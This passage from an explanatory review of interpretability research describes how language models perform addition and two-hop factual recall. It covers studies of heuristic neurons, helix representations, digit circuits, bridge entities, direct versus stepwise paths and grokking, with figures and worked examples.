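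Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on problems that didn't fit. The drop wasn't larger partly because each problem fits several rules. So although each rule supplies only part of the answer, some of the rules that fit a problem may be redundant.

The researchers also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit. A model can apparently have all the relevant heuristics and still fail because their combined effect is too weak.

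Kantamneni and Tegmark studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B. Instead of starting with neurons, they looked at how the models represent numbers. They found that a number a corresponds to a position along a line and on four circles, which they call a generalised helix. On a circle with period T, the position is:

(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit are at the same point, so 36 is 0.6 of the way round and 59 is 0.9. Adding these gives 1.5 turns, which ends halfway round, at 5. On the circle with period 100, the same sum ends 0.95 of the way round, at 95. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm because it works like moving the hand of a clock.

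The other circles are useful alongside the one with period 100 because neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would change the answer. On the circle with period 10, they are 36 degrees apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how much precision matters by adding numbers using only the line that best fits GPT-J's representations. The fit was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.997, but this method got less than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

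To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it one sum and replaced its representation of a number with one from a different sum. Patching in the real activity raised the logit of the different sum's answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer. A nine-parameter helix fitted to that activity raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions that best summarised the activity without assuming any circular structure.

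In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers to the final position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits. But the researchers couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the two numbers' helices. The helix for the sum was a weaker fit in Llama 3.1 8B, which may partly use other methods.

A third account divides the work by digit. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons whose activity depends on the units, tens or hundreds of a sum. They then gave a model 347 + 231, which equals 578, and replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity on 261 + 512, which equals 773. If the digits have separate circuits, the model should answer 573. These are the shares of 200 additions on which the intended digit, and no other, changed:

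| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

All three models write a three-digit number as a single token, so their output format doesn't force them to handle the digits separately. The results are good evidence that they do so to some extent, but many of the swaps failed. The circuits were also large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The percentages differ partly because the studies used different criteria, since a neuron's activity can vary with a digit without much affecting the answer.

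### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same computation. A neuron that responds to a point on the period-10 circle is also a heuristic for a last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons rise and fall with the same periods as the helix. When they replaced those inputs with values calculated from the helix, the neurons were still about 75% as effective. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even results in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. They suggest that some heuristics are fragments of digit circuits, but checked this only in a small exploratory study.

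All four accounts have something that identifies the last digit and something that indicates the size of the sum:

| Account | Last digit | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Lookup features such as 6 + 9 | Features for approximate sums |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Neurons for remainders and digit patterns | Neurons for ranges of results |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 | Circle with period 100, and the line |
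| Baeumel and colleagues | Units circuit | Tens and hundreds circuits |

The match isn't complete. Ameisen and colleagues point out that some important features in Claude, such as those for numbers that start with 9, don't correspond to any of the circles. Nikankin and colleagues also regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism. Whether a large enough set of heuristics counts as an algorithm depends partly on how we define the term.

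If separate circuits added the units and tens of 36 + 59 without sharing information, they would miss the carry and produce 5 and 8, for an answer of 85. An estimate near 92 avoids this error without an explicit carry because it approximates the whole sum.

Baeumel and colleagues identified their circuits on problems without carrying, then tested Llama 3 8B on swaps that should introduce a carry. In one example, they replaced the units circuit's activity on 347 + 231 = 578 with its activity on 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. The probability of answers like 572, with no carry, rose far more than that of answers like 582. So the units circuit seems to supply a digit but not the carry, which must come from somewhere else. This result also doesn't fit a model that picks the number with the right last digit nearest to its estimate, because 582 is closer to 578 than 572 is. Llama 3 8B may represent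 the tens digit more explicitly than Claude does.

The digits aren't fully independent in Llama 3 8B, though. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) found directions in the residual stream that change one digit of an answer, for example turning 423 into 453. A direction found on answers in the four hundreds usually fails on answers with a different hundreds digit. It does work after a particular rotation is applied, but not after random rotations. How the model represents each digit therefore depends on the digit to its left, even if different neurons help to compute them.

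To write the 9 of 95, a model that writes one digit at a time has to work out whether the units produce a carry, but it doesn't need the last digit yet. Baeumel and colleagues studied one such model, Gemma 2 9B, at the point where it writes the hundreds digit. They found a large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit that shrinks in the later layers, and no units circuit.

Even when adding, models may combine an exact part with an estimate. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and examined its activity as it wrote each digit. They calculated a "carry potential" for each column by dividing the total of the column to its right by 10, the one after that by 100, and so on, then adding the results. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a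 carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and the carry makes 6, the first digit of the answer.

The model's activity varied smoothly with this potential instead of jumping from one carry to the next, and errors were most common when the potential was close to a whole number. If the true value is 0.98, for instance, a slight overestimate produces an incorrect carry and makes the digit one too high. As with GPT-J's errors of exactly ten, the exact part is right but the estimate falls on the wrong side of a boundary. The evidence comes mainly from decoding the model's activity, which doesn't prove that the model computes the carry this way.

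### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

The citation in *Polymer* shows that Claude uses an addition feature in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The 6 + 9 feature was also active on a table of costs and on a list of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute when a measurement would end.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this kind of reuse in three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same problems as symbols, as word problems and as Python code, ranked the neurons for each format separately, and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. Then they looked for problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one.

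In the 8-billion-parameter model, copying the activity of shared neurons corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions when the researchers selected those neurons from the top 50 or so per layer. It corrected 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying activity from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format come mostly from the wrong activity in shared neurons, not from a different circuit.

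That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers copied activity at the last position of the prompt, in layers where the model is already working out the answer. The copied activity may simply have contained the finished answer, which would correct the output whatever had gone wrong earlier. The neurons' roles were also less stable than one would expect from the 97% figure. Only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons fitted exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. Partial matches were much more common.

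*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compares whole circuits in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". But they used different circuits for the same input when they had to spell out the expression in words. The circuit therefore seems to depend more on the task than on how the numbers are written.

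### When 9 is both a step and a rival answer

A feature that computes 4 + 5 is useful whether 9 is the final answer or only a step towards it, but the model needs some way to tell these cases apart. Lindsey and colleagues studied this with the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the start of a line of Python that checks whether two values are equal. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed it with 27.

In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 directly raise the logit for "9", as they would if the problem ended there. They also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result and lead to 27. Other features respond to the type of expression, here a sum followed by a multiplication, and favour the circuits that continue the calculation.

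This problem has the same g(f(x)) form as the Dallas question, with 9 in place of Texas. But here the direct effect favours the intermediate result, so it competes with the stepwise path instead of providing a second route to the right answer. Strengthening the features for 4 + 5 wouldn't necessarily help the model, because it would strengthen both the right answer and the intermediate result.

The evidence is weaker than for 36 + 59, because it comes from a single graph that Lindsey and colleagues call suggestive of a general strategy. If their interpretation is right, inhibiting the expression-type features should make the model more likely to answer 9. On the Dallas prompt, inhibiting the "say a capital" features similarly led Claude to answer "Texas".

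## What decides which path dominates on a given input?

The kind of question seems to matter most. In the clearest example, Khandelwal and Pavlick found a visible bridge in Llama 3 (3B) for Spanish antonyms but not for directors' birth years. Other studies suggest that the type of bridge entity, the number of hops, how often the subject and answer appear together in training text, and how early the model finds the bridge also matter. But nearly all of this evidence is about whether a bridge is visible or the answer is right. The best question-by-question measurements of how much two routes contribute come from a different kind of factual question.

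### Scoring how visible the bridge is

Khandelwal and Pavlick built 18 tasks, each of which combines two simpler ones. Besides antonyms, birth years and arithmetic, the tasks include finding a landmark's country and then that country's capital, finding a product's maker and then the maker's chief executive, and dropping a word's last letter and then spelling the rest backwards. Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't describe the tasks in the prompts because stating the relations might push the model towards working in steps. Instead, each prompt gives ten examples, such as film titles with years, followed by a new title, and the model has to infer the answer.

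They used the logit lens to see how highly each layer ranks the intermediate result among all possible tokens. An example's score depends on the best rank at any layer and any position in the question:

bridge score = 1 / best rank

An intermediate result scores 1 if it ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.1 if it ranks tenth. Some tasks have two possible intermediate results. To add 100 to 922 and double the result, the model could add first to get 1,022, or double first to get 1,844 and then add 200. The score uses whichever intermediate result ranks higher.

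The analysis covers only examples where the model answered every hop and the combined question correctly, and six tasks had too few of these. On the other 12 tasks, 82% of Llama 3 (3B)'s examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the bridge usually either ranked first or second somewhere or never reached the top ten. For four other open models, the figure was 77% to 85%. On the task of adding 100 and doubling, however, the scores ranged fairly evenly from low to high, and changing the 100 to 10 changed how visible the bridge was.

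The score makes the split look sharper than it is. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and only ranks 3 to 10 count as the middle. A bridge ranked 11th is above more than 99.9% of the vocabulary, but it falls into the same group as one ranked 50,000th. A high score also doesn't mean that the direct path is inactive.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested whether the visible bridges affect the answer. They took activity from the place where the antonym was most visible in an antonym-to-German run and inserted it into an antonym-to-Spanish run on a different word. This raised the score of the Spanish translation of the inserted antonym, as expected if the activity carried the antonym itself. In the arithmetic tasks, the inserted activity mainly raised the score of the finished answer to the problem it came from, so a visible intermediate number is weaker evidence of a working stepwise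 path there.

A visible bridge also poorly predicts how well a model does. Across tasks, the average bridge score accounts for only 22% of the variation in Llama 3 (3B)'s accuracy (r² = 0.22), and for 8% to 45% in the other four models. Llama often had a visible bridge on questions it got wrong and often lacked one on questions it got right, so the direct path can't be used only for questions the model is bad at.

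### When one shift fits every example

To explain why a model works in steps on one task and not on another, Khandelwal and Pavlick start from an old observation about word vectors. The difference between the vectors for "France" and "Paris" is often similar to the difference between those for "Italy" and "Rome", so adding one fixed vector can turn a country's vector into its capital's. If a whole two-hop task works like this, the model could get the answer by adding a single vector to the input, without computing the bridge.

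To test this, they took 100 examples of each task and found the one shift that best turns the input's vector into the answer's vector. They then applied that shift to the remaining examples and measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and true answers. This is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With invented vectors of two numbers each, and two examples per task, the test looks like this:

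| | First example | Second example | Average shift | Prediction for (0, 2) | True answer | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task A | (1, 1) → (4, 2) | (2, 3) → (5, 4) | (3, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 1 |
| Task B | (1, 1) → (4, 2) | (2, 3) → (1, 6) | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | (4, −1) | 0 |

Task A is a pure shift, so a model could solve it directly. In task B each example needs a different shift, so applying the average shift doesn't work, and the model has to do something more complicated, such as computing a bridge.

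The better a shift fitted a task, the less visible the bridge was. For Llama 3 (3B), the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in average bridge scores across tasks (r² = 0.65). For the four other models, r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

This is the best predictor of the mechanism so far, but it rests on just 12 tasks, three of which differ only in the antonym's language (Spanish, German or French). The correlation also depends on the decoder. When Khandelwal and Pavlick replaced the logit lens with a version of Patchscopes, r² fell to 0.30. They suggest that the logit lens may be better suited to finding these bridges.

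The fit could also be high simply because all the answers to a task are similar. If the answers were (10, 0), (10, 1) and (10, 2), a shift that always lands on (10, 1) would have a cosine similarity above 0.99 with each of them, although it doesn't distinguish between them. This may happen with birth years. Llama 3 splits "1942" into "194" and "2", and the test uses only the first token of each answer, so most film directors share about ten possible answers. A good fit then wouldn't show that the model can get from a film to the right year in one step. The fit of the second hop alone also predicted the bridge score nearly as well (r² = 0.51), while the fit of the first hop predicted almost nothing (0.02), which suggests that the kind of answer may matter more than how the subject relates to it.

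Khandelwal and Pavlick propose that a model uses a single operation for whatever its training has represented well, and works in steps only for the rest. On that view, going from a film to a birth year would take Llama one operation, and going from a word to its Spanish antonym would take two.

The wording of the prompt may matter too. Patel and colleagues, who found bridge features in nearly all of their graphs, used questions that stated both relations. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2" to their prompts, Llama 3 (70B) came much closer to answering every combined question whose hops it could answer. This result concerns accuracy, but it suggests that the same model may take a different path to the same answer when the prompt states the steps.

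### Subjects and answers that appear together

A model is more likely to have a direct path from Dallas to Austin if the two names often appeared together in its training data. This makes ordinary two-hop questions a poor test of the stepwise path. For example, a model could be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It could work out that the year was 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year, or it could answer "the United States" because text about Johansson mentions that country so often.

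SOCRATES is a test set designed to rule out shortcuts. It comes from the researchers who found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely combined two facts without writing out the bridge between them. The set leaves out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions that models can guess. Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models, so the filter can't be perfect. But it removes most shortcuts, so a correct answer is much better evidence that the model took the stepwise path.

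The results depended heavily on the type of bridge. The best models combined the two facts about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. This may be because training text contains far more statements about a country like France than about a year like 1984. So when one of these models correctly answers an ordinary question whose bridge is a year, it more likely took a direct path or made a lucky guess than combined the two facts. The Dallas question is closer to the country case, because its bridge is a place.

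Invented facts are an even stricter test, because no training text can link the subject to the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models given extra training on such facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was invented and the other was already familiar. So a model that has learned both facts may have no working stepwise path, even when a direct path is impossible.

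### More hops and stronger models

Stronger models are better at combining facts they know. On four of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, the compositionality gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion). In the OLMo 2 models, it fell from 74% to 49%. The gains shrank with size, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama was no better than the 70-billion-parameter one. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, but o4-mini writes out its reasoning before answering.

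Newer models can do more reasoning without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in late 2025, got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right when it had to answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The answer is radon, number 86, and it's hard to imagine much text that links Tesla to radon. Success on questions like this is good evidence that the stepwise path has become stronger.

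A larger model can also memorise more, so the direct path has not necessarily become weaker. An earlier study by the SOCRATES group found that larger models were better at recalling the bridge but not at using it for the second hop. How much a model used the stepwise path also varied greatly with the type of prompt.

Questions with more hops might be expected to favour the direct path, because each extra step is another chance for the stepwise path to fail. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, looked for signs of this in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using questions with up to four hops. With Patchscopes, they found the earliest layer at which they could decode the first bridge at the end of the subject's name, and the earliest at which they could decode the answer at the last word of the question. A model that works hop by hop should have the bridge first. These are the results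 for Llama 3 8B:

| Hops | Average layer for the first bridge | Average layer for the answer | Questions where the answer came first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

Liu and colleagues call this reversal layer-order inversion. Their claim that it doesn't occur in two-hop questions is true only on average, because the answer came first in more than a third of those questions but late enough in the rest to offset this.

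Finding the answer at the last word in an early layer seems to prove that the model took a direct route. In a transformer, information from an earlier word can reach a later one only if it was computed in a lower layer. So if the answer is already present at the last word in layer 4, a bridge that forms at the subject in layer 5 can't have produced it.

But the model may have the bridge before Patchscopes can decode it, either in a form that the method can't read or at one of the words in between. Some of the early answers may also be lucky guesses, because a vector from a very early layer contains little information, and a model continuing from it may name a popular country or city that happens to be right. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after removing the 90% of decoded texts least similar to the question. For four-hop questions in Llama, this cut the answer's average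 lead over the first bridge from 1.4 layers to 0.2.

Even a genuine early answer might not affect the output. To test this, Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject, recorded the disturbed activations and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few words did more damage than disturbing the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, it did much less damage than disturbing the subject. Yet in Llama, the answer appears before the first bridge on four-hop questions. In GPT-J, the bridge appeared at layer 5.4 on average and the answer at 9.5. The order of appearance is therefore a poor guide to which route matters. The noise experiment is better evidence, and its GPT-J results suggest that a weak model relies more on a direct route as the number of hops increases.

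Liu and colleagues also write the probability of an answer as a sum over paths, where each term is the probability of the path times the probability that the path gives that answer. Estimates of the path probabilities would show which path dominates on each question, but the study doesn't include any.

### A bridge that arrives too late

The stepwise path can contribute only if the model finishes the first lookup early enough for later layers to do the second. Suppose a 32-layer model can look up state capitals only in layers 8 to 18. If by layer 6 it has identified Texas as the state containing Dallas, it can then look up its capital. If it doesn't identify Texas until layer 20, any support for "Austin" has to come from the direct path, which needs only one lookup.

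Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found evidence that this happens. They studied six open models on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first became decodable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it knew both facts but failed to combine them. In two of the six models, however, the bridge appeared slightly earlier on the failures.

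The researchers then copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the computation continue from there, so that information about Lennon could pass through the early layers again. This method, which they call back-patching, corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which word's vector they moved. This supports the idea that the models contained the necessary knowledge, but in layers the computation had already passed. The percentages are upper limits, however, because a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. With hundreds of pairs to try, some corrections could have happened by chance.

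Biran and colleagues filtered out the questions where the direct path was likely to be strongest, so these results can't show how often the direct path determines the answer because the stepwise path is late. For example, they dropped a question if the model could answer "The spouse of Imagine is". They expect other pathways to exist alongside the one they studied.

The bridge can also be too strong. Pan and colleagues describe 2025 work by Yu and colleagues, who found that errors often occur when late layers weight the bridge more heavily than the answer. Yu and colleagues substantially improved accuracy by adding a mechanism that lets lower layers reuse what higher layers have computed at other words.

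Yavuz found the same kind of error in three small models. Together they got 59 of 60 first hops and all 60 second hops right, but only 35 of 60 combined questions. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. The first half of the stepwise path had worked, but neither the second half nor a direct path was strong enough to replace the bridge with the final answer.

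### Is there one circuit per task?

If the balance between paths varied greatly between examples of a task, the components that matter should vary too. Li and Subramani (2026) measured this variation in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on six tasks, including addition and science questions but not two-hop facts. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they found the 10% of a model's components that mattered most, then checked how many of those also mattered on at least half of the other examples.

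For attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the typical figure was 89% with one method of ranking components and 78% with another. For individual neurons, it was only about 4%. The answer to whether a task has one circuit therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the components.

Neither figure shows whether a model takes the same path each time. Whole MLP blocks are too coarse, because the direct and stepwise paths from Dallas to Austin could run through the same blocks. Li and Subramani found that the shared components weren't even specific to a task. Disabling one task's circuit often damaged another task about as much as disabling the other task's own circuit. Neurons are too fine, because a model that answers every question about state capitals in two steps would still use Texas neurons for Dallas and Georgia neurons for Savannah. Similarly, a lookup unit for 6 + 9 should matter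 in only about one sum in a hundred, even if every sum uses the same method.

Khandelwal and Pavlick's bridge score avoids this problem because it measures whether any intermediate result is visible. By that measure, a few tasks are highly consistent and others are mixed.

### Weighing two routes on each question

To find out which path dominates, a researcher has to measure both paths on each of many questions. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) did this for facts that change over time in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They gave four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020.

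The year can affect the answer in two ways. Information from "2010" can move to the words "Cristiano Ronaldo" and shift the model's representation of Ronaldo towards Real Madrid, which the last word then uses. Alternatively, the last word can attend to "2010" directly, and the MLPs there turn the year into a preference for the right team. Only the first route goes through an intermediate result, a representation of Ronaldo specific to 2010, though this is not a bridge entity like Texas.

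Niwa and colleagues separated the routes by controlling which words could attend to the year. They measured the gap between the logit for the right answer and the logit for an answer that was right in another year. Suppose the gap is 1 when no word can see the year, 2.2 when only the subject can, 1.8 when only the last word can, and 3 when both can. The subject route then adds 1.2 and the direct route 0.8. The subject route's share is:

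1.2 / (1.2 + 0.8) = 60%

This share makes sense only if the two routes' separate gains add up to their joint gain, as they roughly do here. In three of the models, the sum of the average gains was within 5% of the joint gain, and in the fourth it was 7% lower. The gains also added up closely on most individual questions.

Niwa and colleagues found that, counting even tiny contributions, both routes helped in 73% to 82% of the questions where at least one did, depending on the model. When they required a minimum gain of between 0.1 and 0.3, the share fell to between 42% and 66%.

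The balance depended on the relation. The share of the effect that went through the subject was 64% to 75% for questions about which office someone held, but 20% to 46% for questions about which sports team someone played for. Facts that relied more on one route in one model also tended to do so in the others, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.82. This suggests that the balance depends on the fact itself and not only on how a particular model was trained, although two of the four models come from the same base model.

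Weakening the subject route didn't strengthen the direct route, whereas McGrath and colleagues saw compensation when they removed whole layers. The lack of compensation here makes the measured shares easier to trust. Together, the two routes provided 69% to 90% of the year's full effect, and the rest depended on attention from other words to the year.

Word order can also make a route unavailable. A word can't attend to anything after it, so if the year came after the subject's name, the subject route couldn't carry the year, and that information would have to reach the answer another way. Niwa and colleagues used only prompts that begin with the year, so their percentages describe how the models handle that format.

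Blocking attention works here because the two paths carry information from the year through different words. On the Dallas prompt, it could block both paths at once, because they may reach the final "is" through the same attention heads. To get comparable shares for two-hop questions, a researcher would have to change the subject and the bridge separately and check on each question whether the two effects are additive.

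## Why does training leave both paths in place, and what happens when one is edited?

Training rewards a model only for giving the next token a high probability, whichever path produces it. Once a direct link from Dallas makes "Austin" more likely, a stepwise path adds less, but it still helps, and each of its steps is useful for many other questions. Researchers have watched both kinds of path form in small models trained on invented facts. They have also edited single facts in larger models to see whether the model still gives the old answer, although it can do so without a direct path.

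### One error trains both paths

When a model meets the Dallas sentence in its training text, its loss on "Austin" is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave that token. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, and the push on the "Austin" logit is 1 − p. Suppose that "Sacramento" is the only rival and has a logit of 0:

| Direct path | Stepwise path | Probability of "Austin" | Push on each path |
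| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 2 | 3 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

Both paths get the same push because both add to the same logit. A direct path that contributes 2 cuts the push on the stepwise path to about a quarter, and only a much stronger one brings it close to zero. The last two rows have the same loss, so training on this sentence doesn't favour one over the other. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* notes that the loss is the same whether a model memorises the answer or combines two facts.

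Other text trains the two steps separately. A direct link from Dallas to Austin doesn't help a model predict "Texas" after "Dallas is a city in", so the model still has to learn that Dallas is in Texas.

The direct path gets more training when the subject and the answer appear together more often. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, counted these co-occurrences in Wikipedia for 3,000 multi-hop questions. More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once. One question asks for the country of citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, and "Twitter" appeared with "United States of America" more than 35,000 times. Another asks for the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country, and Rivers never appeared with the answer, Donald Trump. A model has many chances to learn the Twitter answer directly,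 but it would probably have to work out the Rivers answer step by step.

### A stepwise path that forms late

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. They created 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random relations to other entities, making 40,000 single facts. They set aside 5% of these facts and chained the rest into two-hop questions. The model trained on all 40,000 facts and some of the two-hop questions with their answers. In one run, the training data contained 7.2 two-hop questions for each fact that had not been set aside.

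After about 14,000 steps, the model got over 99% of its training examples right, but it had never got more than 9.2% of the new two-hop questions right. It had mostly memorised the answers, which amounts to a direct path for each question. After roughly 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of the new questions right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

The bridge entity was readable at layer 5 of 8 throughout the long second phase. At first, replacing the activity there with activity from another question rarely changed the answer, but it did so more often as the later layers learned to look up the second fact. Wang and colleagues measured this on questions from the training set, whose answers the model had already memorised. So a stepwise path formed and gained a large influence on the answers even though a direct path already got all of these questions right.

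The model was already making almost no errors on its training data, so something other than error must have driven the change. Wang and colleagues point to weight decay, a part of training that shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that store less. Memorising everything in this run means storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. A stepwise path needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Stronger weight decay made the stepwise path form sooner, as this explanation predicts. More two-hop examples per fact also helped. With 18 per fact, the model got 96.7% of new questions right before it had finished fitting its training data.

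None of this shows that the memorised answers disappear. The model answers its training questions correctly throughout, so its accuracy on them can't show how much of the direct path is left. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* warns that this kind of training is very different from how leading language models are trained. A large model that sees most of its text only a few times may never complete the process. It would then have memorised answers to common questions alongside stepwise paths of varying strength.

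### A model may have to learn a fact twice

The model in the grokking study never learned to combine two of the facts that the researchers had set aside, even after 2 million training steps. The second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first, and nothing in training pushes the later layers to store a fact that is never used as a second step.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used the same kind of invented data to test the two hops separately. A fact is "practised" in the table below if the training set included two-hop questions that use it, and "isolated" if the model saw it only by itself:

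| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Partial success | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

The second fact is the obstacle. On a single-hop question, the lower layers of the standard model retrieve the answer, and the upper layers only have to translate it into output. A simple linear map could imitate this translation almost perfectly. The map did much worse on two-hop questions, where the upper layers have to combine the bridge with the second relation, a step that isolated facts don't train them to do.

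The looped model runs the same four layers twice, so its second pass can look up any fact that its first pass can, and it doesn't need a second copy of the facts. It also has to represent a bridge it has worked out in much the same way as one it has read. The cosine similarity between the two representations was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one.

Standard language models don't reuse their layers like this, so they may have no working stepwise path for a rare fact.

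Larger models have a similar problem with facts they learn through fine-tuning, which is extra training after the main training run. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* taught four models, including GPT-4o, 693 pairs of invented facts, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer. For the other 243, the models could recall each fact and could usually combine the two in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Researchers call this failure the two-hop curse.

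Storing the second fact in later layers than the first didn't help. When the researchers trained only the first 12 or so layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and only the next 12 on the second facts, accuracy stayed at chance. The later layers had learned about Hay from questions that contained the word "Hay", so they may not have been able to use Hay in the form the first step produces. Training may also have done too little to discourage memorising, since the data had only one two-hop fact for every two single facts.

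The models did better when the second fact was real. After learning invented facts such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, Llama 3 8B correctly answered about 20% of questions about that language's creator or release year when the question did not name the language, and about 65% when it did. The study does not explain why a real second fact helped, but ordinary training text may already have given the model practice in using such facts as second steps.

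Accuracy also rose above zero when the two invented facts appeared in the same training document. The researchers suggest that the first entity then directly predicts the last. If they are right, the model answers through a direct path learned from text that never stated the two-hop answer.

### A direct path between facts that never met

Training can create a direct path even when the subject and answer never appear in the same document. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) taught small models facts of the form a → b and b → c, then tested them on a → c. The models failed until the researchers added examples, called the identity bridge, in which the model had to repeat the bridge term, b → b. With these examples, several types of transformer answered nearly all unseen two-hop questions correctly in the simplest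 version of the task.

To explain this, the researchers analysed a one-layer model that gives equal attention to every word. Each word adds a fixed score to each possible answer. With some invented scores, the Dallas question would work like this:

| Word or phrase | "Texas" | "California" | "Austin" | "Sacramento" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "the state containing" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
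| "the capital of" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The 1 that "Dallas" gives to "Austin" decides the answer. Without it, "Texas", "Austin" and "Sacramento" would tie on 3.

The model gets this score from the word "Texas". The identity bridge trains it to give "Texas" a high score as the answer when it reads "Texas", and the second hop trains it to give "Austin" a high score for the same word. The first hop trains it to give "Texas" a high score when it reads "Dallas". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends towards solutions in which many words share a few patterns of scores. "Dallas" therefore picks up part of the pattern for "Texas", including some of the score for "Austin". The researchers proved that, with one relation per hop and enough entities, the right answer gets the highest score if and only if training includes the identity bridge.

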